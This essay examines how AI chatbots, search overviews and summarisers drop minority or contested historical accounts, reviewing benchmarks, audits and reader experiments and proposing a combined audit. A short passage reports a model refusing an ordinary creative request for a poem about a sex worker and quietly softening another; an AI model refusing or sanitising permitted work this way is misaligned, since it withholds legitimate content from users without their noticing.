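If an account is missing from the answer, either the search never retrieved it or the model received it and left it out. The first problem calls for a better search and the second for better writing. A log of what the model received would show which happened, but outsiders rarely have one. The cited pages are a partial substitute. If one of them contains the missing account, the model probably left it out, although it may have received only an extract of the page. If none does, an outsider can supply a page that contains the account and ask again. If the account now appears, the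 search was probably at fault.

### When the passages disagree

Researchers can isolate the writing step by giving every model the same passages. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consensus or Conflict?* with a test called NatConfQA. They built it from two fact-checking collections, on climate and health, that contain evidence for and against the same claims. Annotators used these to write 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. One question asks how much warming greenhouse gases have caused, and the passages give both 0.45°C and 0.8°C. Questions have an average of 5.6 passages, each about 250 words long.

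Eight models answered the conflicting questions under two prompts. The default prompt only asked for an answer from the sources, while the other also told the model to point out any conflicts. A model judge then calculated two scores:

answers listed = reference answers that the response contains / all reference answers

conflicts flagged = conflicting pairs that the response presents as conflicting / all conflicting pairs

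| Model | Answers listed, default | Conflicts flagged, default | Conflicts flagged, told to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 71% | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 62% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 38% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 51% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56% | 50% | 59% |

The scores for listing answers are worse than they look because about two-thirds of the questions were yes-or-no, and a model that always picked one side would score 50% on those. The models' main fault was leaving answers out. They rarely made answers up, and at least 92% of those they gave were in the passages. Writing out their reasoning didn't reliably help models list more answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which do this, listed fewer than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, which don't.

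Telling the models to look for conflicts helped all eight, much as a better prompt did in the Târgoviște experiment. But it helped least on questions where some answers conflicted and others were compatible. The average share of conflicts flagged rose only from 46% to 53% on those questions, while it rose from 53% to 73% on open-ended questions where all the answers conflicted. Contested events often produce a mix of conflicting and compatible answers. For example, two of three explanations for why soldiers fired might be compatible.

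A human annotator also read 160 of the default responses and found errors in half of them. In 42% of these cases, the model gave one answer and left out the rest. In 17% it merged the answers into something more general, for example by averaging numbers, and in 13% it invented information to reconcile them. Merging and inventing both create false consensus, even though the disagreement was in the model's input.

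*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used longer and messier documents. Its test, ConfRAG, has 1,814 questions, such as whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. Each question comes with an average of 9.6 web pages of about 2,000 words, and the pages openly contradict one another on 57.2% of the questions. The models received five of the pages, chosen at random, and had to group them by answer, state each answer, and list the reasons given for it.

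| Score from 0 to 1 | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping the pages | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Stating each answer | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Listing the reasons | 0.16 | 0.28 |

GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did best at stating the answers, and the other five models scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The scoring program looked for exact keywords and missed some paraphrases, so a model that scored 0.45 may have lost fewer than 55% of the answers. The missed paraphrases may be one reason why even people scored only 0.51 on the 150 questions they did. The models scored lower on giving reasons than on stating answers, which is more worrying for history because an account without its evidence is easy to dismiss. GPT-4.1's score for stating answers fell from 0.48 when there were two answers to 0.32 when there were four.

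ConfRAG can't show whether a model would notice a conflict by itself, because the researchers told the models how many different answers to find. They also removed pages that supported several conflicting answers. For a historical dispute, such pages could be the most useful, because a good survey explains why the accounts differ.

All the models in these two tests are from 2025 or earlier, and neither test is about history. The climate passages came from Wikipedia and the health passages from research abstracts, so both sides of a question had sources of similar standing, whereas an official inquiry and a villager's testimony differ in standing.

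### Source type and repetition

If a model reports only one version, the type of source can influence which one it picks. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models. They used invented people, buildings and events, so the models could not rely on memory. Each of 7,440 test items had two tables about the same invented subject that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers first showed the tables without sources. They then attributed each one to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured the change:

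preference = P(model chooses a version, sources shown) − P(model chooses the same version, no sources shown)

If a model gave a birth date a probability of 50% without sources and 60% when the date came from a government agency, the preference would be 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders to rule out any effect of position.

Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private persons and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also ranked newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers higher.

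Repetition could overturn this ranking. The researchers set one government agency against social media users in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift | Version the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points | Government |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |

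The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of sources. Historians, who count reprints as one source, do the opposite.

An account that appears in one villager's testimony would be at a disadvantage because it has neither official status nor many copies. The official toll for Amritsar comes from a government source, and every newspaper that reprinted it adds a copy. If a truth commission puts hundreds of testimonies into one report, a model may give little weight to how many there are. A discredited story could also outweigh a careful official finding if enough websites copy it.

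The models' ranking of sources isn't always a good guide to the truth. In Guatemala in 1982, interviews and human rights documents recorded rural killings that the newspapers missed. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that marginalized individuals can be more credible than institutions, and that institutional views can drown them out.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by 78% to 79%. Removing duplicates from the model's input would be simpler, but this is hard with real web pages because copies are rarely exact.

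The models had to choose one of two values, whereas a written summary could include both. The experiment therefore shows which way models lean, but not how often they would leave an account out of a summary. Even when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most of the models still chose one of the two values most of the time.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google says more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews, so most readers probably encounter search-based answers there. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 73.4% of those beginning with "why". The rate for politics was only 7.5%. History was not one of the 19 categories, so it is unclear whether Google treats contested events as ordinary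 questions or as sensitive ones.

How often Overviews appear depends heavily on the sample of searches. Just over half of the searches in Xu and colleagues' sample were about sports. Grossman and colleagues found Overviews for 51.5% of a more representative sample of real searches.

On average, 29.8% of the websites that an Overview cited were not on the first page of search results. Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar platforms accounted for 41.4% of the first-page results but 14.2% of the citations. For a contested event, citing these platforms less often could keep out rumors, but also family memories and local testimony.

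The two studies differ on the quality of the sources. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cited more credible websites than the first page of search results, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.65 out of 1. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues found slightly more sources of questionable credibility in Overviews, 11.4% compared with 10.6%. The studies used different searches and ratings, and both used ratings of news sites, which are of little use for judging archives or memorial sites.

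Grossman and colleagues also found that Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite popular, government or educational websites. The search step may therefore give institutions less weight while the writing step gives them more. Nobody has measured the combined effect on minority accounts.

Neither study measures lost accounts. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The most common label for these unsupported claims was "omitted", which means that the claim was missing from the cited pages. It doesn't track what the Overview left out. The "ambiguous" label is more relevant because it marks claims on which the cited pages contradict one another. It applied to 1.4% of claims, but it can't reveal a dispute if every cited page takes the same side.

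A result from Grossman and colleagues is more suggestive of false consensus. They entered 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and 33.4% of the resulting Overviews took a side immediately by opening with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The other side may have appeared further down, and most historical questions do not ask for a policy opinion.

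The sources also change from one search to the next. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same search twice, 66% of the sources cited in either Overview appeared in both, compared with 78% for ordinary results. Changes as small as replacing "what is" with "what's" lowered the similarity further, and answers with less similar sources also had less similar wording. Auditors who ask each question only once could therefore record an account as lost when it would have appeared on the next try.

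### The Holocaust in Ukraine, as chatbots told it in 2023

*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) is the most detailed audit of public chatbots on contested atrocities. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They collected the answers in September 2023, and Copilot and Gemini have since replaced Bing Chat and Bard, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest.

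The researchers compared the answers with the findings of Western and Ukrainian experts on the Holocaust. The best combinations of chatbot and language matched these findings only about half the time. Accuracy was highest on general questions about the Holocaust, at about 70% for Bard and ChatGPT in English. It was lower for less famous killings, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv, and lowest for atrocities against Ukrainians, where none of ChatGPT's answers in Ukrainian was fully correct. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented details, including testimony from witnesses who never existed.

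The judgments also depended on the language. When asked about atrocities against Ukrainians, Bing Chat included moral condemnation or a similar statement in more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers but in none of its English answers.

The audit measured accuracy, not whether rival accounts survived, and each question was asked only once in each language. It also didn't separate what the chatbots found through search from what they had learned in training.

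Nobody appears to have repeated Makhortykh's study on current systems. Makhortykh was still presenting data from September 2023 at a conference in June 2026, according to Bruns (2026) in *Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine*. Bruns also reports that none of the chatbots mentioned how Kremlin propaganda uses this history. In the closest newer test, Policy Genome put seven questions about Russian propaganda claims to six chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini (Euronews, 2026). The language of the question still affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation. But its seven questions about the current war are too few to show how today's chatbots describe the Holocaust.

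### Archives that answer questions

Some archives now let the public question their collections through a chatbot. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi discuss several of these chatbots, including the European Parliament's Archibot, which runs on Claude, and one at the National Library of Luxembourg. They worry that users will mistake the answers for history.

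Their argument starts from what every archive leaves out. A chatbot can search only the digitized part of an archive, which may leave out marginalized groups even more than the full archive does. It then writes an answer directly from a few documents. A historian would search more widely, question each source, and compare the findings with other research, but a user can't tell from a fluent answer that the chatbot skipped these steps.

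According to figures from 2024 that Finn and Khosrowi cite, Archibot based each answer on at most 10 documents from a checked set of 75,000, while the archive had 1.5 million files available. The search therefore excluded 95% of the files. If a dissenting view appeared only in those files, Archibot's answers could not include it, and a user might conclude that nobody had dissented.

The Luxembourg library suggests that users ask its chatbot to "summarise what happened on 1 January 1944". Germany occupied the country then, so a summary of the legal newspapers would reflect the occupiers' censorship. Finn and Khosrowi note that archive chatbots only sometimes warn about bias in the documents.

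Finn and Khosrowi's evidence that users misunderstand these tools consists mainly of online comments, including one that praised Archibot's information as "not intermediated, is not filtered, not opinionated". These comments show that the misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is. One could object that people misread archives long before chatbots existed. Finn and Khosrowi reply that chatbots make the problem worse because they are more error-prone and harder to scrutinize than human experts. Their point about errors may weaken as models improve, but missing documents will remain a problem because even a perfect model can't read a file that nobody has digitized.

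These risks come with a substantial gain in access, as Finn and Khosrowi accept. A search in ordinary language can find documents that share a theme but no keyword or catalog label. For example, it might find the works by Sor Juana Inés de la Cruz that the John Carter Brown Library's heading for women authors misses. Most people who use Archibot would probably not have consulted the archive otherwise, so it isn't quite fair to compare its answers with a historian's work.

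Most of this gain comes from finding documents, while most of the risk comes from the answer the chatbot generates from them. An archive could therefore keep much of the benefit by showing the documents first and stating how much of the collection the chatbot can search. Finn and Khosrowi suggest calling the generated text a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. They also want users to be able to download their chats, so that historians can document how they used the tool and others can check which sources it cited.

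## What historians and ordinary readers find in machine summaries

Automatic scores don't reliably detect softened wording or missing attribution, but a person who knows the sources can often notice both by reading. The historians who have tried this worked with only a few texts each, so they can describe what was lost and explain why it matters, but not say how common such losses are. Experiments on ordinary readers involve far more people and test instead whether a summary changes what they remember or think.

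### Five survivors' testimonies

In 2025 Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, published *Fragments, Not Prompts* in the journal Rethinking History. He had asked ChatGPT to summarize testimonies that five Holocaust survivors recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut.

Luisa D., a Holocaust survivor, fled into the Polish forests as a child. When she was extremely thirsty, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on Luisa's lips, according to ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories*. ChatGPT's summary left this out. In the press release included in Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, Burzlaff argues that this omission alone shows why human historians remain indispensable.

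The problems with the other summaries were less clear-cut. Samuel W. recalled that a German officer praised him for taking 25 lashes in a concentration camp without groaning. ScienceBlog reports that ChatGPT could process these facts but missed how strange it was for him to recall the praise decades later without visible emotion. Jacobo B.'s memories jumped between Kraków, the forests of Eastern Europe and the Austrian Alps. ChatGPT sorted testimonies like his into themes such as "childhood in hiding" and "wartime trauma". Burzlaff's students found this efficient, but it hides the order in which a survivor remembered things.

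A coverage score might count the cut finger as one missing claim among hundreds. It would probably show no problem with Samuel W.'s summary, which included the facts. But none of these losses concerns a minority account, because nobody disputes what Luisa D.'s mother did. The test is most relevant to contested events where an account appears in only one testimony.

### Would a person have kept the detail?

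The Fortunoff Video Archive at Yale has a summary of what is almost certainly the same recording. EHRI's online catalog of Holocaust archives lists it as *Luisa D. Holocaust testimony*. The woman in it has the same name and initial, escaped into the forest with her mother, and later emigrated to Bolivia. The archive's staff summarized her testimony in about 150 words and also left out the finger.

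Catalog summaries of Fortunoff interviews had little room to convey what the speaker went through. In *The Shape of Testimony*, Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski (2026) give an average of 13,622 words for the interviews they studied, so a 150-word summary has one word for every 90 in the source. A catalog entry also doesn't have to convey the speaker's experience, because its purpose is to help researchers find a recording.

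Even so, the entry weakens the case that the omission is a fault specific to machines. A fairer comparison would have historians and a model summarize the same testimonies at the same length and for the same purpose. Readers who didn't know who wrote each summary could then check it for details that other historians had chosen in advance. The historians might not do better, since human summaries of product reviews were not reliably fairer than a model's.

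The entry also shows that a summary can leave out a scene but keep some of its meaning. It mentions that Luisa D.'s mother refused to go to Moscow without her, and that Luisa D. had frequent nightmares. If ChatGPT's summary had no similar details, that would be a more serious omission than the finger.

### Probable words and singular experiences

Burzlaff attributes the omissions to how language models write. They generate likely sequences of words, and they learn what is likely from patterns that recur across many texts. But something that happened to a survivor may have happened to nobody else. A model is therefore likely to handle the typical parts of a testimony well and the singular parts badly. "AI feeds on pattern, frequency, and proximity," Burzlaff says in Scimex, and he wants historians to preserve what doesn't fit the pattern.

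The argument is incomplete, because a model that summarizes a testimony doesn't choose words by how common they are in general. It estimates:

P(next word | the testimony, the instructions and the summary so far)

If the testimony describes a mother giving her child blood to drink and the model has already written "Her mother cut her own", the most likely next word is "finger", even though few texts describe such a scene. Whether the model starts that sentence at all depends on what it has learned about summaries, and summaries of survivors' lives often list places, dates and stages of persecution, as the archive's does. Burzlaff's argument is therefore more convincing about which content a model chooses than about which words it uses.

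The omission doesn't prove that explanation either, since the archive's staff left out the same scene and they weren't predicting words. Rare topics didn't automatically disappear in the earlier experiment on what models treat as important. Researchers could test the explanation by writing fictional testimonies that differ only in whether one important event is typical or unusual, then counting how often summaries include that event.

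Burzlaff also expects a tool that fails on Holocaust testimony to distort subtler histories. That may be true, but models might do better on a dispute over a treaty, where less depends on tone.

### The woman missing from the *Milindapañha*

In a test reported in The Digital Orientalist, Edward Ross gave ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot only a one-line request and a link to the *Milindapañha*. All three left the same woman out of their summaries, but their other omissions differed.

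ChatGPT's list of themes left out the past-life bond, which is a common pattern in Buddhist texts, so the omission matters more than that of an ordinary plot detail. Claude retold four episodes but dropped many of the names and numbers. It also described the Abhidhamma, a body of technical commentary on doctrine, as "Buddhist philosophy". Copilot wrote mainly about the book's purpose and background instead of its story. ChatGPT and Claude cited the source, but their links led only to the top of the page, so checking a line meant searching the whole chapter.

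In January 2026, Ross gave Copilot its own summary as a PDF and asked it to compare the summary with the original and list everything important that was missing. Copilot wrote that the summary "captures the theme but omits almost all narrative substance" and correctly reported that most of the characters and events were missing, but it left the woman out again.

If a user asks which *important* things a summary omitted, the model has to select what is important again and can repeat its first mistake. Asking for every character who speaks or acts would probably work better, because the user could compare that list with the summary. Historians do something similar when they list who ought to appear in a record.

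Ross accepts that the woman isn't a central character, but she is the only woman in the work who takes an active part in the story instead of serving as a philosophical example. Only someone who knows the text can see why her absence matters more than that of another minor character.

Three summaries can't show how often such omissions happen. If each summary includes her with probability *p*, and the summaries are independent, then:

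P(all three omit her) = (1 − *p*)³

If *p* were 0.5, all three would omit her one time in eight, and even if *p* were 0.63, they would do so about 5% of the time. So the test rules out only that these tools nearly always include her. Ross also didn't compare her with male characters of similar importance, so the result can't show that the tools omit women more often than men.

Ross suspects cultural bias, citing a study by Tao and colleagues in which several GPT models' answers to a values survey resembled those from western European countries. Testing this would require summaries of a comparable Western text, where a minor character might be left out just as easily.

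Content restrictions could also cause omissions. In September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write Ross a Latin poem about a *porne*, a Greek word for a sex worker. It did write a Greek poem about a *hetaira*, another kind of sex worker, but alluded only to her role as an entertainer. Unlike with a refusal, users may not notice this omission. A summary of wartime testimony might omit sexual violence in the same way, though one poem by an old model is very weak evidence that it would.

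### Losses before the summary

Some of what a summary lacks may already be missing from the text the model receives. *The gap between facts and understanding* (Burzlaff, 2026) describes a seminar in which students watch a survivor's video testimony before giving the transcript to an AI tool. In one video, a woman describes a reunion with her brother in Auschwitz. The tool presented the reunion as a comfort, but the student who had watched the video knew the woman had seen her brother being led to the gas chambers.

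Burzlaff designed the course so that students would see the tool fail, and he gives examples instead of counts, so we can't estimate how often it fails. We also don't know how much of the error came from the model, because a person with only the transcript might have made the same mistake. Having some students read the transcript without the video would help answer this. The tool was also useful in identifying one survivor's habit of saying "no question about it" at moments of intense recall, which a listener might sense without being able to name.

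People also leave out parts of testimonies when they index them. In *Listening after the end* (2025), Burzlaff reviews Todd Presner's book *Ethics of the Algorithm*, which examines how the USC Shoah Foundation tags its interviews with hundreds of standard terms, such as "deportation" and "liberation". Silences and hesitant recollections often have no tag, so users can't search for them. Presner also warns that search tools can steer people toward famous figures such as Anne Frank and Primo Levi.

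But computation can also bring together traces of someone who left no testimony. Presner's team extracted more than 2,000 fragments about Mala Zimetbaum, a prisoner at Auschwitz, from interviews with survivors and arranged them by themes such as solidarity and escape. A researcher reading one interview at a time would have great difficulty assembling this collection, though it doesn't recover her own account.

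#### Language models on large collections

Larger studies of oral history mostly look for what testimonies have in common. Trainin and colleagues divided 1,668 Holocaust testimonies into 15 parts each. ChatGPT labeled every exchange between interviewer and survivor, then picked the most common topics for each part, such as "Survival in Hiding" and "Family Separation". Both topics fit Luisa D.'s story, but neither would lead a researcher to the cut finger.

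The method wasn't meant to find such details, and reading everything is impractical because the testimonies contain about 32 million words, which would take one person more than a year of full-time reading. Researchers could perhaps find unusual experiences by using the same labels to pick out the exchanges that fit none of the common topics, then reading those.

Wrong labels can also make a testimony harder to find. In *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding*, Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues (2025) had models classify sentences from interviews about the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. On 558 sentences that an expert labeled, GPT-4o scored 88.7% for sorting them into six topics, and the best model scored 82.9% for labeling them positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then used models to label 92,191 sentences from 1,002 interviews. If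 about one topic label in nine is also wrong in this larger set, roughly 10,000 sentences have the wrong topic. The true number could be higher, because people selected the test sentences partly for clarity.

Neither study tested whether the models handled unusual testimonies worse than typical ones, so high average accuracy gives little indication of whose accounts a researcher would miss.

### How 1,912 readers responded to two protests

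Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether historical summaries affect readers' views. They preregistered the experiment, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance, and recruited 1,912 people who resembled the US population in several respects. Each person read about two events:

- the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work
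- the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, when students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of people of color

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of text. One group read summaries from Wikipedia, and the other three read default, liberal or conservative summaries by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

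| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. All three effects were statistically significant but small. With a *d* of 0.14, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

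The liberal version had a similar effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives (0.18 to 0.21 points). The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default version had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. The evidence that GPT-4o's default summaries influence readers is therefore weaker than the evidence that the liberal version does.

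The experiment also can't show that the default summaries were biased and Wikipedia was neutral, because Wikipedia was the comparison text and every group read a summary. The same 0.10-point difference would appear if GPT-4o's text had no effect and Wikipedia's made readers slightly more conservative. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o tended to use liberal framing for many similar events, including anti-Black race riots, but that doesn't make Wikipedia a neutral standard.

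#### Framing without omission

The experiment tests framing in accurate summaries rather than the omission of accounts. In a related experiment on the Seattle strike, reported in *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) kept the basic facts the same by giving ChatGPT five factual questions with their answers and telling it to write a 500-word overview that would allow readers to answer them. They designed the texts this way to prevent the most obvious omissions, but the summaries could still differ in other details, so omission may have played some part in the opinion results.

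These summaries helped people remember facts. In a study of 193 people, those who read ChatGPT's summary answered more questions correctly than those who read a blog post by experts. A larger study, apparently with the same participants as the opinion experiment, found the same advantage over Wikipedia. The advantage remained when readers knew that AI had written the text and when the text had a political slant. But ChatGPT had the questions and answers while writing and the human authors did not, so the results don't show that ordinary AI summaries teach people more.

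The recall test also covered only facts that the summaries were supposed to include. To study the effect of lost accounts, researchers could give people two summaries of equal length that differ only in whether they contain a minority account, then ask who was responsible and whether historians agree.

Such an experiment should probably use an event that few participants know. In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell suggests that opinions shifted because the two protests were unfamiliar, and that they probably would not have shifted for a famous event such as the September 11 attacks. People who know an event well may also notice when a summary leaves out one side.

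### How many people ask chatbots about the Holocaust?

Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of people already use chatbots to learn about this kind of history. According to Makhortykh's *The Mnemonic Paradox*, 18.6% of 1,000 respondents in the US and 12.7% of 1,000 in Germany reported in 2025 that they used chatbots to get information about the Holocaust. The figures don't show how often people did this, or whether they asked for a date or a summary of an event.

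Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information and about four in ten had used them to summarize articles, books or videos. Makhortykh points out that even when a chatbot's answer includes links, users have little need to open them because they already have the information they asked for. They are then unlikely to see accounts that are in the sources but not in the answer.

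## A combined audit from the historical record to the finished answer

Historians look for accounts that never reached the record, while language researchers check whether a summary covers the documents a model received. Doing both for the same event would show how much of its known history reaches a reader and where the rest is lost. The audit proposed here takes all its parts from existing work, but nobody appears to have combined them and tried them on a real event.

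### Four places to look

Trouillot's four moments can serve as a rough plan of where an account might disappear on its way into an AI summary:

| Moment | Closest stage for a model | How an account drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Making sources | Recording and digitization | Nobody writes it down, or nobody scans the page |
| Making archives | Data filtering and retrieval | A filter discards the page, or a search ranks it too low |
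| Making narratives | Summary writing | The model has the account and leaves it out |
| Deciding what was significant | Later reuse | People quote, teach or train new models on a summary that lacks it |

Much of the historical record can be lost before any model is involved. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) holds the equivalent of more than 13 billion pages on paper, film and other analog formats. NARA's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) counts 455 million digitized pages in the agency's online catalog, or about 3.5% of that total. NARA added 129 million pages in its latest year, and at that pace, adding the rest would take almost a century.

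Digitization is also uneven. Riddell and Bassett (2020), in *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, started from complete lists of the novels first published in the British Isles in 1836 and 1838. They looked for 126 of them in four large digital libraries and found 84%, including 95% of the 44 multivolume novels by men but only 68% of the 28 single-volume novels by women. Both groups are small. British publishers had to send copies of new books to certain libraries, so novels should be easy to find and digitize. Coverage of pamphlets and handwritten testimonies is probably worse.

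Even a scanned page is of little use to a model until software converts the image to text. According to *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026), the standard tests of this software underrepresent Black newspapers and leave out community archives, so poor results on such material could go unnoticed. Scanning and transcription can also remove evidence that an account was altered. Finn and Khosrowi mention changes in ink color or handwriting, which a plain transcript won't preserve.

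The parallel is closest for archives. *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition* (2022) points out that archivists decide which records to admit and also write the descriptions and indexes people use to find them. AI developers make similar choices when they filter training data and build search indexes.

Outsiders can rarely check the filtering, but Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) could do so for OLMo-2 in *Critical Confabulation* because that model's training data is public. They searched the data for sentences from a digital collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought, and flagged a document as seen if they found at least 100 matches. Only 21% qualified, but these were much longer than the others and contained about half of the collection's text. A short letter has few sentences to match, so the 21% may be too low.

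### Where the comparison fails

Digitization doesn't fit neatly into the first moment, because a document is usually in an archive before anyone scans it. Omissions are also easier to repair at some stages than at others. A user can ask again if a model leaves out a document it received, but asking again won't recover testimony that no one recorded.

A more serious problem is that an audit counts accounts. Trouillot warns against treating history as "a mere chronology of its silences". In his view, power shapes a story from the start, and its influence can't be removed one stage at a time. Witnesses to the Haitian Revolution belittled it as they described it. Their accounts might appear online, in the search results and in the summary, and an audit would then show no loss.

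The fourth moment is the hardest to measure. Trouillot's *The Presence in the Past* (2024), an online copy of a chapter from the same book, discusses Disney's abandoned plan for a Virginia theme park with an exhibit on slavery. Trouillot accepts that Disney could have got every fact right. The objection was to what the exhibit would mean to its mostly white, middle-class visitors in a country where racism continued. Researchers can trace a summary into textbooks and later training data, but to learn how readers interpret it, they would need experiments like the one on the Seattle strike.

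### Listing the accounts before reading any output

First, specialists from each rival tradition separately list the accounts they know, before anyone sees what a model wrote. One expert isn't enough, because a historian trained in one national literature might not know the other side's evidence. Creanga and colleagues found that language editions shared few sources. For Amritsar, the panel could include a historian of the British army, a historian of Indian nationalism, and someone who has worked with the families of the dead.

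The specialists then merge their lists. They may correct the wording of a rival account but can't delete it if it has an identifiable source. They also have to decide when two accounts count as one. A toll of 379 and a toll of 500 to 600 are clearly different, but 500 and 520 may not be. Every percentage in the audit depends on these decisions, so the panel should publish the merged list.

Each account also needs its sources and a rating of its evidence, with reasons. Four ratings would probably be enough:

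- *well supported*, such as the claim that more than 379 people died at Amritsar
- *open*, where competent specialists disagree
- *weak*, where the evidence is thin but nothing rules the account out
- *discredited*, such as the count of 294 that the British gave up

For a judgment, such as whether martial law in Punjab was justified, the panel can rate only the factual claims behind it. If the specialists can't agree on a rating, they should record both ratings.

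Finally, the auditor checks whether each account is online in readable form. For a search-based answer, the auditor also checks whether the search returned the account, which requires a log from the system. For a closed-book answer, the auditor instead checks whether the account was in the training data, which is possible only for models with public training data, such as OLMo-2.

### Grading the summaries

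The auditors need more than one answer from each model, because answers vary with the wording, the language and chance. They should request both a plain summary and one that preserves disagreement, in the languages of all the groups involved and at two or more lengths, and repeat each combination several times.

Readers who don't know who or what wrote a summary then give every account on the list one of four grades. The examples show how they might grade the Congress account of the Amritsar death toll:

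| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | "The shooting killed 379 people." |
| Alluded to | "The number of dead is disputed." |
| Stated | "Some put the number of dead at 1,000 or more." |
| Stated with attribution and grounds | "The Indian National Congress, which gathered its own evidence, put the number of dead at 1,000 or more." |

An account counts as surviving if it reaches at least the third grade. The readers should mark distortion separately, since a summary can name an account's source and still soften the account.

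It can be hard to tell whether a summary has stated an account that includes a motive. Trouillot gives the example of a strike. A text that reports only that workers stayed away from their jobs hasn't described a strike, because they might have stayed home because of snow. A competent description has to include what the workers thought they were doing. By that standard, a summary that mentions 65,000 absent workers in Seattle in 1919 but no demands would only allude to the strikers' account.

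Hiding who wrote a summary doesn't remove a reader's own loyalties, a problem Creanga and colleagues acknowledge with their annotators. Readers from at least two traditions should therefore grade each summary. If their grades differ, the audit should report them separately, because an average would hide the disagreement.

As a baseline, historians write summaries from the same documents, with the same instructions and at the same length as the model, and the same readers grade them. If the historians also leave out five accounts in 100 words, the word limit probably causes much of the loss.

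### An invented case with 12 accounts

Suppose specialists know of 12 accounts of an invented massacre, and a search-based system writes a summary of it:

| | Accounts | Share of previous row | Share of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the specialists | 12 | | 100% |
| Online | 9 | 75% | 75% |
| Retrieved by the search | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Stated in the summary | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| Stated with attribution and grounds | 2 | 50% | 17% |

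An evaluator who compared the summary only with the retrieved documents would report 4/6, or 67%, survival. Survival from the full record is 4/12, or 33%. Both numbers are correct, but the first covers only the writing step, while the second measures how much of the full record reaches the reader. The last row shows that a reader can judge the basis of only two of the 12 accounts.

The table also helps estimate how much each repair would raise survival. If the model stated every account it received, survival would rise to 6/12, or 50%. If the search found all nine online accounts and the model still stated two-thirds of what it received, survival would also rise to 50%. Scanning the three accounts that are not online would raise it to only about 44%, because the search and the model would still lose accounts at the same rates. These figures are optimistic because a longer list of accounts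 has to fit in the same number of words.

To find out whether the losses are unequal, the auditors have to separate the accounts by how much support they have. Suppose that five of the 12 are dominant and seven are minority accounts, counted by the number of documents that give them:

| | Dominant | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 5 | 7 |
| Online | 5 | 4 |
| Retrieved | 4 | 2 |
| Stated | 3 | 1 |
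| Stated with attribution and grounds | 2 | 0 |

The summary includes 3/4 of the dominant accounts that were retrieved and 1/2 of the minority ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. Measured against the full historical record, it includes 3/5 of the dominant accounts and 1/7 of the minority ones, a gap of about 46 points. Comparing the summary only with its retrieved sources would therefore miss nearly half of the gap.

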